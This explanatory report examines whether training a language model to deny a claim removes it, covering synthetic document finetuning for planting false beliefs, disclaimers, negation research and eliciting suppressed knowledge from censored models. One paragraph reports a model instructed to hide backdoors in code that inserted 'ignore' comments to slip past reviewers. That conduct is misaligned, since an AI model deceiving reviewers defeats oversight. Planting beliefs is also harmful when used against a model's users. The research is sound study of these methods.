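# Whether training a language model to deny a fact removes the fact

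## What it means for a model to hold, deny or lose a fact

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, from which it learns many facts about the world and a fair number of errors. People may later want to remove some of this material, such as a false claim, someone's private details or a recipe for a poison. One easy method to try is denial training, which means training the model a little further on text or answers that call the claim false without giving a reason or the true fact. The model may then answer "that is false" when someone asks about the claim. It is harder to establish whether the claim is gone, because a model can give that answer and still use the claim when it writes a plan or makes an estimate.

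### How a fact sits in the weights

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses its weights, billions of numbers set by training, to compute a probability for every possible next token given the tokens so far. What people call a fact in a model is a tendency of the weights to make some continuations likely and others unlikely, across many phrasings and situations. The weights don't contain a list of facts that could be looked up or deleted.

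Researchers can sometimes trace such a tendency to a particular place in the model. Fact editing depends on this, because its methods change selected weights so that the model gives a new answer about a subject. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) describes one such method, which treats a matrix of weights as a store of keys and values. The key is the model's internal representation of a subject, such as France, and the value is what the model links to it, such as Paris. A claim with many consequences is hard to store as a single pair.

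Training sets the weights by way of the next-token loss. For a document of T tokens it is

loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

so the loss is high wherever the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gives "450" a probability of 0.01 after the words "Bake the cake at", and the document has "450" there. That token adds −ln 0.01, about 4.6, to the sum. At a probability of 0.5 it would add only 0.7. The training algorithm works out for every weight which direction would lower the loss and moves the weight slightly that way. Fine-tuning is the same procedure on a smaller, chosen set of texts, after the main training (pretraining) is over.

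The formula has no term for truth. Fine-tuning on the sentence "It is false that cakes bake at 450°F" raises the probability of "450" after the words that precede it. The model could learn to predict "450" only after that whole opening, including the denial, without changing its predictions for ordinary recipes. Or it could learn to associate "450" with cakes and ovens in general. Either change lowers the loss on this sentence, so only an experiment can show which one happened. If the denial comes after the claim ("Cakes bake at 450°F. That is false."), the model has to predict "450" before any sign of a denial has appeared, which if anything favours the general association.

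### What "believes" is short for

The cake example comes from experiments in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, fine-tuned models on documents that give the right oven temperature for a cake as 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They use "belief" loosely, to mean "behaving consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts", and leave open whether models have beliefs in any fuller sense. The question of denial doesn't depend on settling that, so this report also uses "believes" as shorthand for a pattern of behaviour.

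The pattern can be incomplete. Wang and colleagues also trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model used the cube law to solve a physics problem, but when it was given descriptions of both laws and asked which was more likely true, it picked the square law. Asking whether it "really" believed the cube law isn't very useful, because the answer depends on the test.

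In the same work, the experimenters trained a model on the claim that human reviewers always skip code under a comment telling them to ignore it, then instructed the model to hide backdoors in the code it wrote. When the model had to weigh the claim against the truth, it almost always recognised the claim as false, yet it sometimes acted on the claim by putting "ignore" comments into its code. The model also did this when the claim was only in its instructions, with no fine-tuning, so the result is little evidence of what the fine-tuning did to the weights.

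### Four things that can happen to the claim

Suppose someone now sets out to rid a model of 450°F, by whatever method.

**Suppression** means that the model stops stating the figure, but the figure can still be recovered or still affects other outputs. The model declines to answer or denies the figure when asked for the temperature. But it gives 450 again when a user rephrases the question or trains it a little more, or it writes an oven control program that heats the oven to 450.

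**Removal** is a much stricter standard, requiring that nobody can recover the figure from the model and that nothing the model does depends on it. Such a model is roughly like one whose training data never contained the claim, so it might well guess when asked. Removing a false claim doesn't supply the true one.

**Replacement** puts another fact in the old one's place: the model now gives 350°F, and the oven programs it writes heat to 350°F. The model may still retain the old figure. Slocum and colleagues made the reverse replacement, training 450°F into Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Their training didn't erase 350°F. In one transcript, the model brought up that figure, acknowledged that it was common advice, and settled on 450°F anyway.

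**General damage** means that the model no longer produces 450 because it has become bad at answering questions about baking or temperatures, or at writing coherently. A test that only counts mentions of 450 can't distinguish damage from removal, so experimenters also have to measure abilities that the training should have left intact. For example, after Wang and colleagues trained models on false instructions for making ricin and methamphetamine, they ran the college chemistry questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, and found that the score had not gone down.

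### Denial during learning and denial afterwards

An experimenter can bring in a denial at two different moments.

In one kind of experiment, the model initially holds the value 350°F, and the experimenter trains it on documents that assert 450°F but carry a notice that they are false. The experiment tests whether the notice stops the model from learning the new claim. The natural comparison is a model trained on the same documents without the notice.

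In the other kind of experiment, the model already holds the 450°F claim, from pretraining or earlier fine-tuning, and the experimenter then trains it on denials. The experimenter compares the model before and after this training to see whether the denials removed the claim.

A result on one of these questions does not carry over to the other. A notice might fail to keep a claim out while later denials weaken it, or a notice might work well at the moment of learning and be useless a week later. Implanted facts (claims, usually false, that experimenters have trained into a model) add a complication, because the model first had a true fact on the same subject. If denials make it go back from 450°F to 350°F, they may only have uncovered the older fact. A model that has held an error since pretraining may have no older fact to fall back on.

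### The tests, and what each can miss

A **direct question** asks for the fact itself, in multiple-choice or open form. This test is easy to run, but it is also the one on which denial training is most likely to appear successful, since the training consists of denials. It also doesn't distinguish belief from pretence. When Slocum and colleagues instructed a model to pretend that a false claim was true, the model scored well on direct questions, and the score fell once they added an instruction to scrutinise its own reasoning. The score also depends on which answers the experimenter counts. In these experiments an AI judge sorted open answers by whether they were closer to the true fact or the false one, and the experimenters discarded ambiguous answers. They also discarded refusals, which made up about half of the untouched model's replies and a fifth of the fine-tuned model's on questions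 about events after the end of the model's training data. Discarding these answers is reasonable when measuring implanted facts, but in a study of denial it could hide suppression, which may show up as refusals and evasions.

A test of **downstream use** sets a task in which the fact matters but nobody asks for it. For the cake, Slocum and colleagues had the model write code for a smart oven and build a web page with a sample recipe. They also asked about safety rules in commercial bakery kitchens, where the claim has consequences one step away, and for a rough estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, where the oven temperature affects how long ovens last. The dispute over denial depends mostly on tests like these, but they are noisy. A maintenance budget depends on many things besides oven temperature, and a model could write a sensible one without using the temperature, so the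 claim's absence from a remote task is weak evidence that the claim is gone. An unprompted mention can also mislead, because a model may raise a topic readily without taking the claim as true. Models fresh from narrow fine-tuning sometimes raised the implanted topic in answer to distantly related questions, and when asked what they had recently learned, they named it about equally often whether the question called the information true or false.

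**Challenge in conversation** tests whether a model keeps a claim under pressure. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had just learned something false and should answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". They also asked models to find errors in a passage that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. If the model abandons the claim, either the belief was shallow or the model yielded to pressure. A model that keeps the claim may do so partly because it has had little practice at doubting itself. In the reasoning that Slocum and colleagues examined, models switched sides in at most 10% of cases, and the researchers suspect that current training gives models little reason to criticise what they already believe.

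A **linear probe** bypasses the answers. While a model processes a text it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, its activations. The experimenter records these for statements known to be true or false and fits a simple formula to them,

p(true) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers chosen to separate the true statements from the false ones, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The experimenter then applies the formula to "cakes bake at 450°F". Slocum and colleagues fitted such a probe on 200 statements from general knowledge. It mostly classed implanted claims as true, but it did so as well for claims that the model had only met in its instructions and that it often dropped under challenge. A reading of "true" may mean little more than "true in the present conversation". When they fitted stricter probes with implanted facts among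 the examples, the probes could tell most of the false ones from genuine knowledge. Even that need not amount to disbelief, as Slocum and colleagues point out, since the training documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do and the probe may have picked up on that.

The **retraining test** comes from work on unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model and keep the rest. The experimenter takes a model that seems to have lost a set of facts, fine-tunes it on some of them, and checks whether the others return. If relearning fifty of a hundred baking facts brings back the other fifty, the information was still in the weights. The facts have to be independent of each other, or the model could infer the other facts from the ones it relearned. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that many unlearning methods fail under a little further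 fine-tuning, and they describe a test of this kind as stricter than any they ran. If the other facts don't return, that still doesn't prove they were removed, because another method might recover them.

Slocum and colleagues group several of these tests under the name belief depth. An implanted fact is deep to the extent that it generalises to tasks and reasoning where it is only indirectly relevant, survives scrutiny and direct challenge, and has internal representations that resemble those of genuine knowledge. A fact can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. Belief depth measures how thoroughly a fact has been implanted, but it does not include the retraining test, so a low score after denial training would not show whether the fact had been removed or only suppressed.

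### How experimenters put a false fact in

Researchers can study denial better if they know what the model learned and when. Nobody knows this precisely for facts learned in pretraining, so many experimenters implant a fact themselves. They usually use synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which means fine-tuning the model on many model-written documents that treat a claim as true. Wang and colleagues describe the steps.

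1. The experimenter starts from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. For the cake it would cover the 450°F standard and supporting details about technique. A second description gives the true state of affairs, for use in the tests.
2. From the false description the experimenter draws a list of key facts.
3. For each key fact a language model proposes types of document in which the fact might turn up, such as news articles, textbooks or academic papers.
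4. The model expands each type into specific ideas and writes several documents for each idea.
5. The model criticises and revises each document, so that it fits the description and reads more realistically.
6. The experimenter fine-tunes the target model on the documents with the ordinary next-token loss, as though they were more pretraining data.

Wang and colleagues at first said the revision step had a large effect. They corrected this in June 2025, after finding a bug that had prevented the model writing the first drafts from receiving the description. Once they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

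Slocum and colleagues mixed 40,000 synthetic documents, of about 500 tokens each, with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also began each synthetic document with a short marker, which they excluded from the loss. Without these measures, the model too often mentioned the implanted fact where it was irrelevant. Using more distinct prompts to generate the same number of documents made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions but a large difference to its answers to indirect ones. A model trained on paraphrases of one text could state the claim about as well as a model trained on more varied documents, but made less use of it.

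Facts implanted by synthetic document finetuning (SDF) often reach considerable belief depth, more than instructions or fact editing achieve, but claims that contradict basic knowledge stay brittle. A later LessWrong post, *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, mostly follows the same stages as the original SDF recipe and uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write most of the documents.

### Retracted papers

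Denials of this kind also occur routinely outside the laboratory, when journals retract papers. A retracted paper stays in circulation, and the journal publishes a separate notice withdrawing it. The scientific text used to train a model may include the paper, the notice, both, or neither.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three models on 161 retracted articles that had drawn heavy attention online. All had been retracted before October 2023, early enough for the models' training data to cover the retractions. He gave the models, which had no web access, each article's title and abstract and asked whether the journal had retracted it. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B answered yes for 29 of them (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B for 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B for 19 (12%). The models wrongly identified only around one in a thousand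 articles in good standing as retracted. All three correctly identified the same 14 retracted articles, whereas independent answers at those rates would have overlapped on about 0.5 articles. This suggests that the models had learned something about some of the retractions, although the reasons they gave for them were usually wrong.

Thelwall's figures show how seldom a model reports a retraction when asked directly, but not how often it relies on a retracted result in other work. In many of the negative answers, the model just noted that the abstract did not mention a retraction, which suggests that it had used only the text in the prompt. Thelwall allows that the information may be in the weights in a form that a title and abstract don't retrieve.

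For many retracted papers, a language model may have had no denial to learn. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, and estimates that it contains about 12,200 of them. For 79% of these, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. That percentage comes from a sample of 145 papers, which an AI model read with almost no human checking. The title matching also failed its first quality check, after which Gracia tested its precision on 150 new cases and found 145 correct. He also has a commercial interest, since he co-founded the company that develops the measuring instrument. Even so, the 79% figure would have to be far too high to change the conclusion that many of these papers appear without any notice of retraction.

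Gracia also tested five models on 59 corrected errors in European Union law. Without documents to consult, the models mostly gave neither version, but when they gave one, it was the erroneous version 45% of the time. Shown both versions side by side, they did hardly better than chance. When each version carried its date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose the corrected text 99 to 100% of the time. This test was easy because the label nearly states the answer, and the label was in the prompt rather than in the training data. Gracia proposes that the builders of training collections attach such labels, including retraction notices, to documents so that they can drop, replace or flag texts that have since been corrected. If they only flag a text, a model would see the claim and its denial together during training, and Gracia did not measure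 the effect of a label in that case.

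## Training on text that calls a claim false

Fine-tuning a language model on the sentence "It is false that the capital of France is Berlin" raises the probability it gives to "Berlin" after the words "It is false that the capital of France is". The model uses the same weights to complete "The capital of France is", so "Berlin" may become more likely there too.

The more the model's prediction depends on the opening words "It is false that", the less the training carries over to text without those words.

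### A toy calculation

This is an illustration with made-up numbers, not a measurement. Suppose that only Berlin and Paris can fill the gap. Write s for the log-odds of Berlin over Paris in the plain sentence, and s + d for the log-odds in the denied one, so that

p(Berlin, plain) = σ(s)

p(Berlin, denied) = σ(s + d)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds into a probability. The number s stands for the weights that both sentences share, and d for whatever the model does differently because of the opening words. At the start s = −4 and d = 0, so the model gives Berlin 1.8% in both sentences.

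When the model is trained on the denied sentence alone, the loss at the city is −ln σ(s + d). Its slope with respect to both s and d is −(1 − σ(s + d)), so each training step raises both numbers by the same amount. For the denied sentence to give Berlin 90%, s + d has to rise from −4 to ln 9, or about 2.2. That is an increase of 6.2, split equally between s and d, so s rises by 3.1 to about −0.9 and the plain sentence gives Berlin about 29%. The model is then about sixteen times as likely to name the wrong capital as it was before training, even though the training sentence was true.

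The outcome changes a good deal if training starts from a different point or also includes plain true sentences ("The capital of France is Paris"). In every row below, training stops when the model gives Berlin a 90% probability in the denied sentence.

| Starting values | Training text | Berlin in the plain sentence, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| s = −4, d = 0 | denied sentence only | 1.8% → 29% |
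| s = −1, d = 0 (a plausible claim) | denied sentence only | 27% → 65% |
| s = −10, d = 0 (an absurd claim) | denied sentence only | 0.005% → 2% |
| s = −4, d = 3 (a model that already expects falsehoods after "It is false that") | denied sentence only | 1.8% → 8% |
| s = −4, d = 0 | one plain true sentence per denied sentence | 1.8% → 14% |
| s = −4, d = 0 | ten plain true sentences per denied sentence | 1.8% → 1.5% |

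In the last two rows, a plain true sentence adds the loss −ln(1 − σ(s)), which pushes s down with a force of σ(s), while the denied sentence pushes s up with a force of 1 − σ(s + d). These forces start at 0.02 and 0.98, so s still rises at first. The upward force shrinks as the model learns the denied sentence, and the downward force grows as s rises. After they balance, s falls again while d keeps growing. With equal numbers of the two sentences, Berlin's probability in the plain sentence peaks at about 17%. With ten plain sentences for each denied one, it never gets above 6%. Longer training would drive Berlin's probability towards 0 in the plain sentence and 1 in the denied one, because a very negative s and a very large d bring both losses towards zero. So the loss doesn't force a model to learn the denied claim, but the denied sentence alone does nothing to keep Berlin's probability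 in the plain sentence where it was.

If the denial comes only after the claim, the model cannot use it when predicting the claim, so a model that gives "Berlin" a 90% probability in the denied claim also gives it 90% in the same sentence without the denial.

The same arithmetic also bears on the question of removal. Suppose the model already holds that Berlin is the capital, with s = +4 and d = 0. The denied sentence then gives Berlin 98% before any training, its loss at the city is close to zero, and the little force that remains pushes s further up. Nothing in this sentence would make the model drop the claim. (Training a model to answer "no" to a question about Berlin is another matter, because there the denial itself is what the model has to predict.)

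The weakest assumption is that the change is split equally between s and d. In a real network, either one could account for most of it, and it takes an experiment to find out which.

### Documents with a warning at the top

Slocum and colleagues ran such an experiment, though for another purpose. They worried that future models might recognise synthetic documents as fake and refuse to learn from them. Before fine-tuning, they added clear signs of falsity to every one of their usual synthetic documents, which assert a false claim throughout. By default, they used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open Meta model already trained to act as an assistant, and implanted one fact at a time.

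The claims fall into four groups, based on how believable each was beforehand. "Egregious" claims, such as a cube law of gravity, contradict basic knowledge. "Subtle" claims are technical falsehoods, such as the idea that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air. The other two groups concern recent events, one from before the end of the model's training data and one from after it. An example is the false report that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022.

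The basic warning called the text "a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer version added a summary of the false story and pointed out which parts of it were false. Both are bare denials in the sense used here, as neither explains why the claim is wrong. (An expert's rebuttal in place of such a disclaimer is a different treatment.)

Both warnings lowered belief in the egregious claims. They had "little to no impact" on the more plausible ones, which the models came to believe about as much as they did without any warning. More obvious warnings, such as "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan", also lowered belief only in the egregious claims.

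Slocum and colleagues also tested whether models are less likely to adopt a false claim from conversations than from documents. They fine-tuned on synthetic chats in which an assistant repeats the claim, computing the loss on the user's words as well as the assistant's. They put the warning at the start of either the user's message or the assistant's reply. Putting it in the user's message reduced belief slightly more, but again only for egregious claims.

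When the models were given one of these documents and asked whether it could be trusted, they readily identified the disclaimer and recognised the document as false. Slocum and colleagues leave two explanations open. The models may not use this ability during training, or they may recognise that the document is false and learn its content anyway. The two are hard to tell apart by the loss, because training adjusts the weights according to the error at each token, and recognising that a document is false reduces that error only as far as it helps predict the words.

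Related experiments gave similar results. Whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none made no difference to what the models believed. Before fine-tuning, the Llama model rated the documents on most topics as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents carrying the warning, but it still learned from them. The researchers also trained one model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about synthetic document fine-tuning before using the method on that model. This did not affect how well it learned the false facts.

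The toy calculation suggests why a warning works on gravity and not on golf, although Slocum and colleagues did not test this explanation. Without a denial, enough training brings any claim, absurd or not, to 90% in the plain sentence. With a denial, part of the change goes into d, and s has to cover only half the distance. For an absurd claim, that leaves s far below zero, at 2%. A plausible claim starts close enough to even odds that half the distance brings it to 65%, so the model would still mostly answer with the falsehood. Two other findings fit this explanation. Across 24 false facts without warnings, the probability that the original model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question predicted how deeply the fact would take hold, with r² near 0.6 on most tests. Egregious facts also gained more from additional documents, while plausible ones had mostly taken hold by 10,000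 documents.

These experiments test whether a denial stops a model from learning a new claim as fact, and their setup made that rather difficult. A single notice preceded about 500 tokens of confident assertion, and the ordinary web pages in the training mix would seldom have stated the true fact, so little in the training data countered the claim. The experiments don't cover documents that deny the claim each time they mention it, which might work better or worse.

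### Asking the model to pretend

Slocum and colleagues got a very different result when they fine-tuned a model on chats that opened with a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation. The prompt contained the whole false story, a label calling it a false set of facts, and an instruction to talk as though it were true. The assistant then repeated the false claims, as in the other chats. When the researchers tested the model without the system prompt, it did not believe the claims, even the plausible ones.

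The same instruction was less effective at the top of a document than in a chat. It entirely prevented belief in the egregious claims and substantially lowered scores on the test in which a model sees both stories and picks the one more likely to be true. But only the chat version consistently prevented belief in the claims.

Slocum and colleagues think that the instruction directs the weight changes to a part of the model that handles role-play and leaves its ordinary truthful behavior alone. In the toy model, this means d absorbs nearly all of the change. This is plausible, because an assistant model has been trained extensively to play a role while an instruction is in force and to stop when it isn't, but has had little training on confident articles that carry a notice saying they are false.

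A simpler explanation may be that the model had less to learn. If the prompt already contains the false story and an order to repeat it, the model can predict most of the assistant's replies before any fine-tuning, so the loss starts low. The longer warning on the documents also summarised the false story, yet the model still learned the plausible claims, which is evidence against this being the whole explanation. But the variants differ in several respects at once. None of them put the full story in a chat's system prompt and called it false without asking the model to pretend, so it is unclear how much of the protection came from the pretending and how much from the chat format or the position of the notice.

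The effect of training depends on what the model learned to do with the false text. When a notice only described the text as false, the model still produced that text in its normal voice. When the model was instructed to pretend, it stopped making the claims once the instruction was removed. Slocum and colleagues tested an intermediate case by starting their ordinary training documents with a short marker, which reduced unprompted mentions of the claim but hardly affected belief in it. So whether a model mentions a claim can depend on a marker even when its belief in the claim does not.

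### Whether the trouble is negation itself

A rival explanation is that language models are bad at negation. If "false" and "not" have little effect on how a model processes text, it would process a denied claim much like an asserted one, and the explanation would not need an argument about the loss.

Two of the findings above are evidence against the simple version. The models recognised the warnings when asked, and the warnings reduced belief in egregious claims, so they must have had some effect during training. A weaker version remains possible, in which a model processes denials well enough to report them but too weakly for them to affect what it learns. In the toy model, this corresponds to d starting near zero instead of at 3, and the plain sentence then ends at 29% instead of 8%.

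Most research on negation tests how well a model reads it. An experimenter puts a negation in the prompt and checks the model's answer, without changing the weights. To test whether a model learns from negation, an experimenter trains it on negated text and then checks its behavior without that text in the prompt. Poor performance on either test doesn't prove that the model would do poorly on the other.

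#### Reading "not" in a question

Current models still make mistakes with negation in a prompt. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) made 105,048 examples by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six existing test sets. A typical example changes "What is the capital of Spain?" to "What is not the capital of Spain?", so that any city except Madrid is a correct answer. They looked only at cases where the model had answered the original question correctly.

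The eight models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71% of these cases when the question was negated, and Llama 3.1 8B did so most often. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 52% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%, so the problem is not limited to small or old models. Repetition was more common where a model had been more confident of its original answer. Yoon and colleagues screened their questions for grammar and ambiguity, but questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" are strange, and a model that has learned from human users might reasonably take some of them for typos.

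Yoon and colleagues traced what happens inside four open models when negation works. Attention heads are the components with which a model draws on earlier tokens. Under negation, some of them put less weight on the word, such as "Spain", that leads to the original answer. Others put more weight on the words that fix the kind of answer wanted, and certain neurons then make a default answer of that kind, often Paris, more likely. In one head of Gemma 3 12B, attention to the word that leads to the original answer dropped from 36% to 9% when the model avoided that answer, but only from 38% to 17% when the model repeated it. Subtracting the average change that negation made to the model's activations at the last token of the prompt brought the original answer back in up to 49% of cases.

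So when a prompt contains "not", these models suppress an answer that remains available. This finding concerns the processing of a single prompt, and the study did not train any model on denied claims. Still, it resembles the division between s and d, which combines a shared association with an adjustment for negation that can be too weak.

Yoon and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 12B to make the adjustment stronger. For each question they computed target scores for the first token of the answer,

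target = plain scores + β · (negated scores − plain scores)

where β is at least 1 and just large enough for some other token to beat the original answer by a margin. The margin grows with the model's confidence in that answer. They trained the model towards this target on negated questions and penalised any change in its predictions on the plain ones. The share of cases in which the model changed its answer went from 58% to 97% on the kind of question used in training, and from 47% to 85% on the five other test sets. Its accuracy on plain questions stayed where it was. The penalty plays the part of the plain true sentences in the toy: it holds s in place, so that the training has to work through the difference between the two contexts.

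#### Knowing that a negated statement is true

A model that answers incorrectly may still have processed the negation. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared what models answer with what a linear probe can read from their activations. He asked six base models, which have only been through pretraining, whether each statement in 748 pairs of negated statements about geography was true. Each pair had one true statement, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" (Bokaro is in India), and one false statement.

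He scored both the probes and the answers by how well they separated true statements from false ones. A score of 0 is chance, 4.54 is the highest value that the number of pairs allows, and a negative score means that the model tends to reverse true and false. The probes reached 4.54 in all six base models, but the answers did so in only two, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B. The answers of OLMo 2 7B scored 0.80 and those of Apertus 1.5 8B scored −0.88, and both models said "False" to almost everything. The answers of two Gemma 3 models also scored well below their probes, but these models put so little probability on the words "True" and "False" that their scores mean less.

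The weaker models may have judged statements by whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". Laubrock fitted another probe on plain statements only and applied it to the negated ones. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, it labelled true negated statements as false and false ones as true, so it seems to have detected only whether the city and the country match. He did not check statement by statement whether the models' answers followed this signal. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues, the score for the answers rose to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and 4.54 in Apertus, while the main probes stayed at the ceiling. The example dialogues for both models included thousands of requests to judge statements true or false.

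These results are also about reading. They undercut the claim that language models cannot process negation, because the combination of fact and "not" was present inside every model, and two base models used it without error. They apply only loosely to the warning experiments, since Slocum and colleagues used a much larger, post-trained model, and their warnings relied more on words like "false" and "fake" than on "not". But the backward probe may still be relevant to those experiments. If a model's representation of truth mainly tracks whether two things go together, a text that mentions Berlin and the capital of France together may strengthen the link, whatever else it says about them.

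#### What an older benchmark shows about learning

Much of the pessimism about whether models can read negation comes from results on earlier models, and those results are out of date. *This is not a Dataset* (García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues, 2023) presents 381,300 short sentences for models to label true or false, built from WordNet, a database of word meanings. About two thirds contain negation. Without any fine-tuning, LLaMA 65B correctly labeled about 96% of true sentences of the type "Bills are commonly part of birds" but only about 3% of their negated versions, because it called nearly everything true. Flan-T5 and Vicuna, which had been further trained on instructions or dialogues, tended to call any sentence with a negation false.

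The fine-tuning half of the work has held up better over time. García-Ferrero and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna 13B on correctly labelled sentences and tested it on facts that had not appeared in training. The results depended heavily on the mix of sentences used for training.

| Sentences used in training | Accuracy on plain sentences | Accuracy on sentences negated at the verb |
|---|---|---|
| plain and negated | 95.5% | 96.0% |
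| plain only | 95.7% | 6.2% |
| negated only | 4.5% | 96.1% |

In the last row, every label in the training set was correct. The model learned that "Bills are never part of birds" is false, along with many thousands of similar cases, and then marked plain statements of other true facts as false too. It applied what it had learned from negated sentences to plain ones, as though the negation weren't there. Training on both kinds removed the problem, much as plain true sentences do in the toy. The parallel is limited because the model carried over a habit of labelling rather than a particular fact, and it was learning to judge sentences, not to write them. The model also didn't learn negation in general. When the researchers trained it on one of their eleven sentence patterns at a time, the skill did not transfer to all the others.

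García-Ferrero and colleagues suspect that the training objective is part of the problem. Negation words are infrequent and do little to help predict the words around them, so ordinary text gives a model only a weak signal for learning negation. Rezaei and Blanco (2025) suspect much the same in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*. They added two pretraining tasks about negation, which improved results by 1.8 to 9.1% on CondaQA, a set of questions that require reasoning about negated text.

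Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, had earlier changed the loss itself. They added an "unlikelihood" term, built on negated sentences, to the usual objective of BERT, a model that fills in missing words. The term has the form −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives a chosen word, so it penalises the model when p is high. The ordinary loss never does this directly. The change again improved the reading of negated sentences, and BERT's average error in completing negated factual sentences fell to 4%. In the two-city toy, applying the same kind of term to "Berlin" in the *plain* sentence gives −ln(1 − σ(s)), the same loss as a plain sentence that names Paris. The losses match only because there are two candidates. With thousands of possible cities, lowering Berlin's probability could just as well raise Madrid's as Paris's.

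Weak negation and the shared weights can therefore both be part of the explanation. A model that responds more strongly to the words "It is false that" starts with a larger d and should learn less of the claim as true. None of these studies tested how much this matters by fine-tuning several models on the same denied claims and checking whether the models that handle negation better come to treat fewer of those claims as true.

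## Training a model to deny or withhold what it knows

Denial training can also teach the model to give the denial as its own answer. The experimenter fine-tunes the model on chats in which a user asks whether cakes bake at 450°F and the assistant replies "No", "I don't know", "I can't discuss that" or something false. The loss is usually computed only on the assistant's words, so the model isn't trained to predict the "450°F" in the user's question. Unlike unlearning methods that lower the probability of the words stating a fact, this training affects the model's knowledge of the fact only to the extent that its choice of answer depends on that knowledge.

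### What the loss changes

Take again the toy model that wrongly holds Berlin to be the capital of France, with s = +4 (98% in the plain sentence). When a user asks "Is Berlin the capital of France?", let

p(yes) = σ(s + r)

where r is a general readiness to say yes to questions of this kind, starting at 0. Training on the answer "No" pushes s and r down equally. For p(yes) to reach 10%, their sum has to fall by 6.2, so each falls by 3.1, and the plain sentence still gives Berlin 71%.

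If the experimenter trains the model to deny a hundred different claims, each claim has its own s but all of them share r. Every example then updates r, while only one in a hundred updates any particular s, so r accounts for nearly all of the learned denial. That changes if the training also includes claims the model should affirm, because a general habit of answering no would get those wrong. In every row below, training stops when the model answers yes 10% of the time to a claim it was trained to deny.

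| Questions in the training set | Berlin in the plain sentence, before → after |
|---|---|
| one claim to deny | 98% → 71% |
| 100 claims to deny | 98% → 98% |
| 100 claims to deny and 100 to affirm, all of which the model holds | 98% → 86% |

If training continues until p(yes) is 1%, the value in the last row falls to about 35% and the one in the middle row stays at 98%. These numbers are made up, and a real model could also learn a separate habit for each topic. If all the denied claims were about France and all the affirmed ones about chemistry, the model could fit both sets by learning to say no about France, and the affirmed claims would do little to make it change the fact.

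A refusal is even easier to learn this way, since the same few words fit every question and the model can produce them without using the fact. The same is true of "I don't know", which looks exactly like removal when the question is direct. Training a model to give a false answer such as "Madrid", however, teaches it a competing claim. Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims by training on chats in which the assistant repeated them, so a model trained on false answers may learn them as facts, at least in part.

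### Chinese models on censored topics

Models from several Chinese developers often refuse or falsely answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, examined whether such models still hold the true answers.

GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on twelve topics, and Qwen3-32B answered each one five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using ten to tune their methods and 90 for the test. They gave refusals a middle score and false statements a low one, so questions that the model answers falsely were more likely to be selected than those it always refuses.

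To compile the reference facts, the researchers collected 20 answers to each question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which answers such questions accurately. A second model split the answers into single facts, such as "Liu Xiaobo was one of the main drafters of 'Charter 08'". The researchers merged near-duplicates, checked each fact with a third model, and kept those that appeared in at least three of the 20 answers. This left more than 1,500 facts. The reference is what several American models agree on, which is probably good enough for names and dates but less so for disputed events.

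Casademunt and colleagues then tried several methods for getting more honest answers. Some changed only the prompt or the format of the conversation, while others altered the model's activations or fine-tuned it on honest answers about unrelated matters. None gave the model information about the censored topics.

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a smaller model, gave 26% of the reference facts over ten answers to each question, counting a fact if the answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. Fine-tuning on honesty data raised this to 73%. Changing only the prompt raised the share for DeepSeek-R1-0528, a much larger model, from 26% to 92%. Qwen3-32B had less to recover, since it gave 69% of the facts without any help. No method eliminated false answers.

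The recovered facts must have been in the weights already. With the same change to the prompt, the share of facts that DeepSeek-R1 mostly contradicted also fell, from 25% to 4%. One of the methods produced much longer answers, which have room for more facts, but length wouldn't explain the drop in contradictions.

Some of the methods may have worked by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, also made the Qwen models more truthful, and so did filling the prompt with random chat. Fine-tuning on the same Alpaca questions with answers written by DeepSeek made them less truthful. The original Alpaca data and the random chat were milder interventions than the retraining test because they supplied none of the missing facts, so the recovery is strong evidence of suppression.

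#### Judging their own false answers

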